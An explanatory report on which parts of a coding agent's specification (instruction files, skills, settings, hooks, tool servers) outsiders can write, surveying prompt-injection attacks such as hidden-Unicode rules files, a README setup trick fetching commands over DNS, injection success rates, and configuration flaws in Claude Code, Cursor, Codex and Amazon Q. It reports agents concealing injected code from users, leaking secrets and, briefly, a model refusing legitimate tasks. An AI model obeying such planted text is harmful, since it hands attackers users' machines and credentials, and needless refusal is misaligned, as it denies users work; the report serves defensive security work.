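# Which Parts of an AI Agent's Specification May Safely Come from Untrusted Sources

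## What an agent's specification contains and who can write to it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished the task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and OpenAI's Codex read a software project's files, edit them and run the tests. The agent program around the model is ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads, carries out the model's tool calls, and enforces any limits someone has set.

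The user's request is only a small part of what directs such an agent. The *agent specification* is everything that determines how the agent behaves before and during a task: prompts, instruction files, skills, settings, tool definitions and plugins. Much of it sits in project folders that other people wrote and users download. Some of those people are *untrusted sources*, meaning neither the agent's operator nor its user has authorised them to direct the agent. Whether they may still safely supply some parts depends first on what those parts are and who can write to them.

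### How files travel between developers

A *repository* is a project's folder of files and the history of every change, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. *Cloning* a repository copies it onto another machine. Someone without the right to change the original can propose a change through a *pull request*, which a maintainer reviews and merges or refuses. A *package registry*, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a public store of finished software that other projects download by name. A *CI (continuous integration) pipeline* is a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish the software when the repository changes. These jobs often hold passwords or access tokens.

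Write access to the main branch, which most people download, therefore matters a great deal. In August 2026 advice to maintainers of Claude Code plugins, Red Hat argues that every attack on a plugin's users must first get malicious code onto that branch. It asks that a second person review every pull request, including those from senior maintainers. But the same advice includes a counterexample, in which whoever runs a remote tool server changes what it returns without touching the repository.

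### The parts and their authors

Anthropic documents Claude Code's parts file by file, mainly in *Explore the .claude directory* and *Extend Claude Code*. Other agents have close equivalents of these parts under other names.

| Part | Who usually writes it | When it takes effect | Model reads or program executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's vendor; users and teams can add to it | Session start | Model reads |
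| User request | The person at the keyboard | On sending | Model reads |
| Instruction files | Project maintainers and contributors; users keep private ones | Session start; in subfolders, when the agent reads a file there | Model reads |
| Skills | Maintainers, users, employers, plugin authors | Name and description at session start; the rest on use | Model reads; some contain commands or scripts |
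| Project settings | Maintainers | Session start, and mostly again after an edit | Program applies |
| Hooks | Whoever writes the settings, skill or plugin around them | At a set event, such as a file edit | Program executes |
| Tool servers | An outside developer writes the server; a maintainer or user writes the entry that connects it | Session start; full tool definitions on demand | Program connects; model reads the tool descriptions |
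| Environment variables | The user, the employer or a settings file | Session start | Program and its commands use them |
| Permission rules | Users, maintainers, employers | Before a tool call | Program enforces |
| Plugins | Third-party developers | While enabled | Both, depending on the contents |
| Workflow prompts | Maintainers, often with outside text inserted | When an event starts the automated job | Model reads |

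The system prompt is the vendor's opening text to the model. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's, but other people can write to it. A team can commit an *output style*, a file of instructions that goes into the system prompt, and select it in the project settings. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), output styles influence the model more than instruction files or skills do, and by default a custom style removes the standard instructions on security concerns and on running tests before declaring work complete.

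An *instruction file* is a plain-text file in a repository that an agent reads for guidance on build commands, layout and house style. Over 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its own site. One such file can guide agents from several companies. Copilot reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2026), and Anthropic now lets Claude Code read AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, the agent program sends CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message directly after the system prompt, so a maintainer's text arrives in the same kind of message as the user's request.

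A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task, such as preparing a release. A skill file is mostly text for the model, but according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, it can also contain lines that Claude Code runs as commands, inserting their output before the model sees anything. A project's skill can also override a command that ships with the program by using the same name, so a user who types that name gets the repository's version.

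*Project settings* are machine-readable configuration that the agent program itself applies, and they include commands that it can run. In Anthropic's order of precedence, a repository's settings override the user's general settings, but the user's private settings for that project, command-line options and the employer's managed settings all override the repository's. Permission rules combine differently. A repository's rules that allow an action take effect only after the user trusts the folder, while rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first apply immediately. This difference seems right, because a stranger who can only add restrictions can disrupt a session but gains no new power over the machine.

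A *hook* is a command in the settings that the agent program runs at a set moment, without the model deciding to. One of Anthropic's examples runs a code formatter after every edit. If the user, the project and a plugin each register a hook for the same event, all three run.

*Tool servers* give an agent extra tools, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic keeps a newly added server private to the user by default, but a team can share one through a file in the repository. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates two risks. The first is that the server's code can have the same flaws as any other software. The second is that the model treats each tool's description as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer the agent even if the code is sound. A *plugin* may bundle tool servers with skills, hooks and commands.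 Red Hat observes that a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a server, and that the user approved only the install, not the individual steps.

Workflow prompts run unattended. For example, a maintainer writes a prompt for sorting new bug reports, and the pipeline starts an agent with it whenever a report comes in. The prompt is usually only part of the agent's specification. Agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for running Claude from other programs, also load the repository's settings, instruction files and skills unless the developer turns that off.

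The distinction between what the model reads and what the program executes is less clear in practice than in theory, because text the model reads can lead it to run commands. If an AGENTS.md file lists test commands, agents will try to run them, according to the AGENTS.md FAQ. The model's judgement and the permission rules come between the text and its execution, but the user may not. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place and lets most of them run without asking the user.

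### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of text, which includes the system prompt, the request, the instruction files, every document the agent opens and the output of every command. A database program can parse a query separately from the values that users type into it, but a language model has no such separate channel. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the system, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this weighting is a learned tendency and can fail.

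An attacker's instructions often sit in material that the agent handles for some other purpose, such as a web page or a bug report. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Yang and colleagues count it among the weaknesses that appear only when someone interacts with a running agent. Instruction files and skills are different because the agent program deliberately presents their text as guidance. A model that follows this text is behaving as its designers intended, so an attacker who can write to an instruction file or skill doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data.

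For the same reason, a written prohibition is a weak safeguard. Anthropic concedes that Claude follows a "never do this" instruction most of the time but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file that contains a prompt injection. It recommends hooks and permission rules for anything that must hold, because the program enforces them whatever the model produces.

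Yang and colleagues built a scanner that uses a language model to audit skill packages for embedded injections and excessive privileges before use. The scanner must treat the files as hostile, because injections in them can also affect the model doing the audit. Red Hat's claim that skill text is the one surface with no automated defence is therefore slightly overstated, although it is based on a real limitation, which is that code analysis tools can't analyse prose.

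### Origin, integrity and authority

The question "Is this file safe?" combines three questions that have separate answers. *Origin* is who wrote a part of the specification and how it arrived. *Integrity* is whether anyone has altered that part since its author finished it or a reviewer approved it. *Authority* is what the part may make the agent do.

A formatter hook from a well-known maintainer, unchanged since review, has a trustworthy origin and good integrity, but it still runs with all the user's access to the machine. A remote tool server may belong to a reputable company and still return something different tomorrow, so its integrity is uncertain even though its origin is clear. A stranger's README has an unknown origin, but if the agent can only read files and answer questions, the worst result is a wrong answer. A signed build record gives evidence about origin and integrity but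 not about authority.

In some places, agent programs already base a setting's authority on where it came from. Claude Code saves a user's standing approvals as allow rules in a private settings file inside the project folder. It applies these rules without waiting for the user to trust the folder, because Anthropic considers the file the user's own. If Git tracks the file, the file could have come with the repository, so Claude Code waits for the user to trust the folder before applying the rules, as it does with any others.

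A limit on an outsider must also be stored where the outsider cannot change it. Claude Code can hand side tasks to *subagents*, helper agents with their own prompts. One sample in Anthropic's documentation is a code reviewer that can read and search files but not edit them. Claude Code enforces this restriction, but the list of permitted tools is in the same file as the reviewer's prompt, so anyone who can rewrite the prompt can also add tools to the list.

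### An example repository

Tidetable is a hypothetical JavaScript library that turns tide-gauge readings into printable tables. Two maintainers can merge changes, and a few dozen strangers have sent pull requests. A developer who has never met any of them clones the library to fix a bug and opens the folder with a coding agent. Seven files in that folder can affect what the agent does.

| File | What it contains | Who could have written it |
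|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | A description and installation steps, for human readers | The maintainers, or anyone whose pull request they merged |
| `AGENTS.md` | The test command and style rules | The same people, or an agent that drafted it for them |
| `.claude/skills/release-notes/` | Instructions for writing release notes, and a script that collects recent changes | A stranger: a maintainer copied it from a public marketplace |
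| `.claude/settings.json` | A hook that formats each edited file, and a rule that allows the test command | A maintainer, or a contributor whose change they merged |
| `.mcp.json` | An entry that connects an issue-tracker tool server | A maintainer wrote the entry; another company writes the server and its tool descriptions |
| `package.json` | The package manifest: dependencies, and what the test command actually runs | The maintainers, contributors, or a bot that updates versions; other people write the dependencies |
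| `.github/workflows/triage.yml` | A prompt that has an agent label new issues | A maintainer wrote the prompt; anyone who opens an issue writes the text that the job inserts into it |

Git's history records which account committed each line, but not that the release-notes skill came from a marketplace or what the issue-tracker server will return next week. The files also depend on one another. `AGENTS.md` names the test command and `settings.json` allows it to run without confirmation, but `package.json` determines what the command does, so a reviewer who reads only the first two files has not seen what the command will run.

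The README has the least formal standing of the seven. Claude Code loads it at the start only if an instruction file imports it, and Anthropic supports such imports for any text file in the project. But an agent that has to install Tidetable will very likely open the README anyway.

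## Instruction files and READMEs that arrive with a repository

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly used files like Tidetable's `README.md` and `AGENTS.md` to make agents write malicious code or give away secrets. These files look like the safest parts of the specification for a stranger to supply, because they are plain text and nothing in them runs when a developer clones the library.

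### The Rules File Backdoor

Cursor, an AI code editor, takes project guidance from rules files, and GitHub Copilot reads similar ones. Developers write these files themselves, copy them from public collections or receive them with a cloned project. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security published an attack that uses these files, called the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file that looks harmless but contains further instructions in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has many such characters, including ones that control how letters join or which way text runs. A person reading the file cannot see them, but the model receives them with the rest of the text.

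When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it added a line that loads a script from an attacker's server. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an order not to mention it, and the agent's reply to the user left it out. Copilot did the same, according to SC Media. The attack only required the agents to write a line of code, not to run a command. The damage would come later, in the browser of anyone who opened the page.

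Once a project contains such a rules file, the file affects every later session of everyone working on the project. Forks (other people's own copies of the project) often contain it too. Code review offered little protection at the time, since GitHub's pull request page didn't display the hidden characters either.

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor said the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub responded similarly in March, saying that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting what Copilot suggests. On 1 May, however, GitHub began to display a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. Someone who clones the project and opens the file in an editor without first viewing it on github.com won't see the warning.

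Anthropic classified a related problem as a flaw in its own product and fixed it in early June 2025. *Claude Code*, a disclosure on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how injected text could make Claude Code run commands without the user's approval. These commands leaked secrets through DNS requests, the lookups that turn site names into addresses.

The vendors' answers are more consistent than they look. Anthropic's flaw was in the program's approval check, whereas Pillar's attack didn't bypass any check. Cursor read a file it is meant to read and wrote code the user could inspect. Still, Cursor and GitHub expected a lot of their users, who could not see the instruction and had no particular reason to look for one extra line in a generated page.

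### Hidden text in real repositories

In May 2026 attackers tried a method similar to Pillar's. The Hacker News (2026) describes TrapDoor, a campaign that spread credential-stealing software through more than 34 packages on three public registries. The same attackers opened pull requests to add rules files and CLAUDE.md files with hidden instructions to well-known AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. According to Notebookcheck, the instructions were in zero-width characters. An agent that followed them would run a supposed security scan that collected secrets and sent them out. Socket, a security company that analysed the campaign, thinks the attackers were testing whether such files could get through ordinary open-source review.

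Some reports of invisible characters do not concern agents. In GlassWorm, an October 2025 campaign that Knostic counts among attacks on developers' editors, the attackers used these characters to hide program code from scanners. The campaign reached at least 35,800 installations.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common hidden instructions are. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories for text that GitHub does not display but an agent would receive. They found hidden text directed at AI in 107 repositories, most of it benign or self-serving, such as directions for how an agent should write. Only four repositories contained attacks, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two, so there were only two distinct attacks. In one, the project's lead developer had added an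 encoded instruction to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other directed coding agents to download and launch a whole training run without asking the user first.

Hidden instructions almost never used invisible Unicode characters. These characters appeared in 1,777 of the READMEs, mostly for legitimate reasons such as emoji and Persian spelling. The researchers decoded every case by hand and found only one that contained an instruction for agents reading the README, which was to praise a certain contributor's commits. Nearly all the other hidden text directed at AI was in HTML comments, which don't appear on the rendered page. A further search of 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories found no attacks.

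Judging by these numbers, a developer who clones a popular project is very unlikely to meet a hidden attack in its README. The numbers are less reassuring about instruction files, because the census did not cover them and both Pillar and the TrapDoor attackers chose them. The census also left out visible malicious text. Hidden characters are in some ways easier to handle than visible text, because software can detect or remove them without understanding them.

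### The 0DIN demonstration

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) describes an attack that uses no hidden text. The two researchers, from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, built a repository for an invented deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running.

Claude Code read the setup notes and installed the listed requirements. When it tried to use the tool, the tool stopped with an error message that gave a command for initialising it first, as many real packages do. Claude Code ran the command, which started a setup script. The script looked up a configuration value in a DNS record that the attacker controlled and executed whatever came back. This opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands as the developer, with access to any passwords and keys in the developer's environment. The developer's terminal displayed two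 routine status lines.

Reviewing the files would not have revealed the harmful command, because it was never in them. The attacker could also change the command at any time by editing the DNS record, without a new commit, so keeping to a reviewed version of the repository would not have protected a developer from such a change.

Hall and Engelbrecht overstate the case, however, when they write that the repository held no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The repository held a script that ran whatever a remote server returned, and a careful reviewer should object to that even if the server returns nothing harmful today. A scanner could look for the same pattern. But many legitimate installers also download and run code, so the scanner would raise many false alarms, and a reviewer who is used to such scripts may let this one pass.

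A person who followed the same setup notes would also have lost control of the machine, but with an agent, more happens without anyone looking. The developer made one request, and the agent read the error, picked the remedy and ran it. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script fetches.

### How often agents follow malicious text

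Demonstrating an attack doesn't show how often it succeeds. The main measurement for rules files is from 2025, when Liu and colleagues hijacked AI code editors through rules files, templates and tool servers. Nakibly and Babo cite success rates of up to 84% from that work.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, took 500 real READMEs from projects in five programming languages and inserted instructions to send a private file elsewhere, worded to fit the surrounding setup steps. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, and the success rate was as high as 85%.

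Direct commands worked best, while the agent tended to skip instructions phrased as suggestions. It usually complied with instructions to upload a file or copy it to a server, but seldom with instructions to email the file to someone, although the data leaves the machine either way.

The attack succeeded even more often when the instruction was one link away from the README, and its success rate fell only when the instruction was several links deep. Kao and colleagues conclude that agents should follow at most one level of links. Their own results seem to undermine this remedy, since one level was among the depths where the attack worked best.

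The same team used simulated tools to test four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models tried to carry out the malicious instruction in 46% to 79% of cases. This measure is looser than the first because no data had to leave a machine.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in 1,920 runs across 20 real repositories. They placed malicious code in build and test files, so their study concerns what code an agent will run more than which claims in a README it will rely on. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4 and allowed to act without asking for approval, leaked a planted secret in 45.5% of runs when told to run the tests, 24.9% when told to set up the project, 14.8% when told to add a feature and 8.6% when told to fix a bug.

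How the agent treats a file seems to depend on the task. During setup, it often examined the build configuration and warned the user about suspicious lines. When it ran the tests, it mostly treated the test files as tools to use rather than code to inspect, and it rarely warned the user even after reading the malicious code. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not reliably reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

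Nakibly and Babo measured the lowest rates when they replayed 43 real attacks they had found in issues and pull requests, again with simulated tools. Four of five recent models never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied eight times. Some of this resistance also blocked the legitimate task, since Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases.

| Study | Model | Where the malicious content was | Success rate |
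|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | README text | Up to 85% |
| Kao and colleagues | Four other models, simulated tools | README text | 46–79% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Code in build and test files | 8.6–45.5%, depending on the task |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Luna, simulated tools | Hidden text in issues and pull requests | 19% |
| Nakibly and Babo | GPT-5.6 Terra; Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5; simulated tools | Hidden text in issues and pull requests | 0% |

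Newer models are probably harder to fool, but the table is not clear evidence of steady progress because the attacks differ as much as the models do. Many of the real attacks were crude, with forged system messages that order the agent to abandon its task, whereas Kao and colleagues wrote theirs to pass as normal setup steps. None of these studies tested the same README text on both an old model and a current one. The closest comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that Codex was about as vulnerable with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4, and that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination. Attackers can also adapt to the model they face. *Trojan Horse* (October 2026) reports that repositories tuned automatically against an agent still defeated Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

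### What instruction files are worth

If text from strangers is risky, a developer could have the agent ignore any instruction file that came with a cloned project. How much this would hurt the agent's work depends on how much the files help. They are at least popular. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a finding by Galster and colleagues that 90.6% of repositories configured for agent tools include one.

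The measured benefit of instruction files is small. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. These developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files did slightly worse than no file at all. Both kinds led agents to explore and test more, and running costs rose by over 20%.

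Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs. Claude Code solved 24 of 45 attempts without the file and 25 of 45 with it, while Codex went from 30 of 51 to 29. With only 17 tasks, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Khatri's explanation is that the agents failed because they made poor engineering choices, which a description of the project doesn't correct.

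One repository's file contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished in about a quarter less time. This pattern comes from five tasks, and Codex showed nothing similar. Khatri also cites Lulla and colleagues, who found that instruction files reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced.

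Banning these instruction files would only slightly reduce the number of tasks agents solve. It would have a larger effect on how well their changes fit the project. Gloaguen and colleagues found the files useful for conveying unusual local practices, and a maintainer may well reject a correct change that ignores those practices. The researchers also found that agents follow the files' instructions closely, which makes malicious files effective too.

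The greater weakness of a ban is that it would cover little. Attackers can write in READMEs, comments and error messages, and the 0DIN attack used setup notes and an error message. An agent that may not read such text can hardly repair software.

### Whether text is harmless because it cannot execute

The claim is true of the file itself, since text in a README has no effect until a reader acts on it. For most of the history of software, that reader was a person who could stop and think, but an agent with a command line may act within seconds. Taking away the command line doesn't remove the risk, because in Pillar's demonstration the agent only had to write a file.

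Attempts to filter out malicious text have gone poorly. Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models as detectors, and none caught malicious READMEs reliably without also flagging too many harmless ones. They also gave 15 people three poisoned READMEs each, and nobody identified the malicious instruction. The participants were asked to improve clarity, so people looking for an attack might do better, but most developers open a README to learn how to install something. Legitimate setup notes include many commands to run and files to copy, and a malicious step can look just like them.

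An agent has to read project text to be useful, so the limit belongs on what it can do as a result. OpenDevin, one of the agents that Kao and colleagues tested, found the private file and tried to send it out, as the README directed. The transfer failed because the agent was running in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that blocked outgoing traffic. That block was a security control, and it worked even though the README had completely fooled the model. Kao and colleagues understate this when they attribute the failed transfer to a gap in capability rather than in security because OpenDevin followed the README as readily as the other agents did.

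The harm in Pillar's example was in the agent's finished work, so a sandbox would not have removed the extra line from the web page. That case calls for someone to review the changes before they are used. The reviewer has a fair chance of catching the problem, because the script was in plain view even though the instruction that produced it was invisible. Training models to give repository text less weight than the user's request also makes them less likely to follow such instructions.

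For Tidetable, this means the developer can let the agent read everything in the folder, including the strangers' contributions. The agent should run the tests and the setup steps in an environment that contains none of the developer's keys and cannot contact arbitrary servers. Setup is harder to isolate because installing dependencies normally needs a network connection. The developer can allow the package registry and little else, but must also block DNS lookups of arbitrary names, which carried the attacker's command in the 0DIN demonstration and the stolen data in the Claude Code flaw.

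## Claude Code's project settings and the commands they could run

The attacks on instruction files and READMEs needed a model to act on what it read. The agent program applies project settings itself, so an outsider who can write to them doesn't have to trick the model.

Two researchers at the security company Check Point reported three such flaws in Claude Code between July and October 2025. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described all three on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them. Each flaw came from a feature that is useful to teams. Claude Code keeps shared settings in the repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same behaviour. Anyone who can get a maintainer to merge a change can therefore alter that behaviour for everyone else.

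The flaws also involve the *trust prompt*, the question whether the user trusts a folder, which Claude Code asks when it starts somewhere new.

### Hooks that ran after one general question

Besides formatting code, teams use hooks to tell Claude when its code breaks the house conventions, or to block changes to production files.

Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a settings file with a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code in the project folder, it displayed a trust prompt stating that it might execute files "with your permission". After they chose to proceed, the calculator opened immediately, without another prompt. An attacker could have put any command in the hook, and it would have run with all the user's access while the session looked normal.

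The researchers had expected a second question because Claude Code asked the user before running shell commands that the model proposed. It gave the user no chance to check a command that a stranger had committed to the repository, although such a command needed checking more.

Anthropic responded by rewriting the warning. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, describes the flaw as a startup message that didn't make clear that accepting it let Claude Code execute the folder's files without further confirmation. On this view, the program worked as designed but the user was badly informed. Donenfeld and Vanunu instead class the flaw as remote code execution, in which an outsider can run commands on someone else's machine. Anthropic's view is defensible, but even with a clearer warning, a single yes still lets every hook run, and the user may not know which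 commands they have approved. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned finer controls. Its current security page describes a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers but mentions none for hooks.

### Settings that approved tool servers for the user

Claude Code has to start a local tool server before connecting to it, so the server's entry in a project's `.mcp.json` file includes the command that starts it. By the time Donenfeld and Vanunu tested these entries, Anthropic had added a warning about such commands to the startup dialog, so the researchers looked for a way to run one without the user's consent.

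Claude Code has two settings that approve tool servers in advance. One approves every server in the project's file, and the other approves servers by name. They are meant to give new team members the team's database or GitHub tools without manual setup. But both settings could go in the repository's settings file, so whoever wrote the request to run a server could also approve it.

When the researchers started Claude Code with both files in place, the command ran immediately, and the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered trust prompt. Rewording the prompt could not have helped, because the attacker's command would already have run by the time a cautious user read the warning and chose to leave. The model was not involved, since the program starts tool servers while it sets up the session.

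Anthropic changed the program so that no tool server starts before the user approves it, even if the repository's settings contain an approval. The flaw this fixed is listed as CVE-2025-59536, a number from the public catalog of security flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes it only as code from a project running before the user accepts the trust prompt, but Check Point uses the number for the flaw in tool-server approvals. MITRE's description doesn't fit the original hooks flaw, in which the command ran after the user had said yes.

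### An environment variable that sent away the API key

Environment variables are named values, set outside a program, that the program can read. One of them sets the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. According to *Environment variables*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, it lets users route those requests through a proxy or gateway, such as one an employer runs to monitor usage.

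A repository's settings could set this address too. Donenfeld and Vanunu first used the variable to pass Claude Code's traffic through a monitoring program on their own machine. Several requests went out before they had answered the trust prompt, and every request contained their full API key, the secret that identifies a customer's account and lets its holder spend the account's money. An attacker who put their own server's address in a repository's settings would have received the key of anyone who used an API key to run Claude Code there.

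This attack runs no command on the user's machine, so a reviewer who checks settings only for commands would miss it. The harm can also spread beyond one machine, because Anthropic lets customers group API keys into workspaces, and all the keys in a workspace share its stored files. With one developer's key, an attacker could delete colleagues' files, add malicious ones or use up the team's credits. Anthropic doesn't normally let anyone download files that users have uploaded, but the researchers found a way around this and recovered an exact copy of one. A developer who works alone and stores nothing in a workspace would mainly risk a large bill.

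Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21852, by making Claude Code wait for an answer to the trust prompt before it sends any API request, so the key can no longer be stolen silently. But as Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the fix, a repository can still choose the address where requests are sent, so a user who says yes could still send the key to a stranger.

Anthropic now documents that most environment values set by a repository don't take effect until the user trusts the folder. Variables that export telemetry, which is data about how people use the program, never take effect from a repository, except for a few values that turn the export off. Headers that carry credentials get less protection, though an API key seems to deserve at least as much as telemetry. According to Anthropic, these headers need the user's approval if they come from an employer's server-managed settings, but if they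 come from a project, they follow the ordinary rules for environment values.

### The dates of the reports and fixes

| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Advisory published | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025, without a CVE number | 1.0.87 |
| Tool-server approvals | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025, as CVE-2025-59536 | 1.0.111 |
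| API address | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026, as CVE-2026-21852 | 2.0.65 |

The dates come from Check Point. The version numbers come from the official CVE records, except the one for hooks, which comes from BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patched remote code execution and API theft flaws in Claude Code*. BeyondMachines dates the fixes to September, October and January, each later than Check Point's date. These appear to be the months in which the advisories circulated. GitLab's listing of the hooks advisory is also dated five days after Anthropic published it.

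The fix for the API address probably reached users before 28 December, the date Check Point gives. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) names 2.0.65 as a version that contains the patch, and Anthropic had released the later version 2.0.71 by 16 December, according to Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, an account of separate flaws that the software company Sonar found. Check Point's date may be when someone confirmed the fix.

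Both CVE records list no known exploitation. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the assessments were made on the same days as the advisories, and worms have planted settings of this kind in real repositories.

### The same design in other products

Other companies' agents also started tool servers from files in a repository, and researchers found similar flaws in them.

Cursor did ask the user before it started a new tool server, but it tied the approval to the server's name rather than to the command the user had seen. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that once a user had approved a harmless entry, anyone who could write to the repository could change the command under that name. Cursor then ran the new command every time the user opened the project. The researchers reported this on 16 July 2025, and version 1.3, released on 29 July, asks again after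 any change to an entry, even an added space.

Cursor had a second weakness, unrelated to tool servers. Workspace Trust, the editor's version of the trust prompt, was off by default. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reports that a repository could therefore include a task that ran as soon as someone opened the folder.

OpenAI's Codex CLI had a less obvious problem. It loads tool servers from a configuration folder that normally belongs to the user. Mill and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-61260* that a file in a repository could point Codex to a folder inside that repository instead, and Codex then started the servers listed there without asking. It was reasonable for Codex to trust the user's own configuration, but it also let an outsider choose which folder it treated as the user's.

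OpenAI received the report on 7 August 2025 and on 20 August released version 0.23.0, which no longer allows the redirection. *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 0.23.0 as vulnerable, but Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and found that it worked, so the entry is probably off by one version.

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, had a very similar flaw in 2026, months after the others became public. *MCP Auto-Execution*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the assistant read a tool-server file from the open project and started the servers listed in it. Those servers inherited the developer's whole environment, which often includes live credentials if the developer works with cloud services. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April, and Amazon deployed a fix on 12 May.

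AWS and Wiz disagree about whether the user had to trust the workspace before the command ran. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user must first trust the workspace when prompted. Wiz found no prompt and no check of workspace trust. The Hacker News (2026) describes the disagreement more narrowly, as one about the lack of a separate consent step for the tool servers. Even if AWS is right, a developer who trusted the workspace had no chance to refuse the server's command. Amazon Q now flags an untrusted server and lets the developer reject its command before it runs.

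Wiz also recommends giving each started program only the environment variables it needs. A formatter, for example, doesn't need cloud credentials. This is a useful addition to a consent prompt because it limits the damage when the user approves the wrong thing.

The underlying mistake is older than coding agents, and better models will not fix it. Wiz lists similar flaws in the editor VS Code from 2020 and in an npm extension from 2021. Nizry calls trust in configuration files an old security flaw that still applies to new tools.

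### What a setting changes

The settings in a single file can have very different authority, and the reported flaws suggest sorting them by what they do. A setting may describe the project or session, run a program, grant a permission, or change where credentials are sent.

| What the setting does | Examples in Claude Code | What an outsider could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the project or session | Model, reply language, reasoning effort | Worse or more expensive work |
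| Runs a program | Hooks, tool-server entries, a script that supplies the API key | The user's access to the machine |
| Grants a permission | Rules that allow an action, approvals for tool servers, extra folders, the permission mode | Actions that the user would otherwise have had to approve |
| Changes where credentials go | The address for API requests | The API key and what it unlocks |

Claude Code accepts most descriptive settings from any file, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. For example, a repository's settings can specify deeper reasoning, which uses more tokens and costs more. Anthropic makes an exception for the labels in the model menu, so that a cloned repository can't rename the choices a user sees. Despite their name, output styles are more than descriptive and deserve the same caution as an instruction file.

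Vendors should make rules that cover all settings that can run a program. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped tool servers from starting before the user approved them. Nizry later found that two other settings in the same file, a script meant to supply the API key and certain hooks, still ran commands before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed both in version 2.0.71. A rule that nothing from a repository may start a program before the user agrees would have covered all three.

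Settings that grant permission are easy to overlook because they do nothing on their own. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) records another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-33068, published in March 2026. A repository could select a permission mode that lets the agent act without asking. Claude Code read this choice before deciding whether to show the trust prompt, and then skipped the prompt. A repository's settings could still select that mode until version 2.1.257, but Claude Code now ignores the choice unless it comes from the user or the employer.

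Anthropic lets a repository turn on a block that stops Claude's file tools from reading outside the project, but a repository can't lift a block that the user has set. A repository also can't create exceptions to the user's block by listing folders as allowed. A related block on writing also stops the file tools from editing Claude Code's settings files, even inside the project, because an edit could remove the block.

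A program has to judge each value separately, because settings stored together can belong to different groups. The block of environment variables, for example, can hold both a harmless preference and the address that receives the API key. Some settings also belong to more than one group. The script that supplies the API key runs a program and handles a credential, so it should meet the conditions for both groups.

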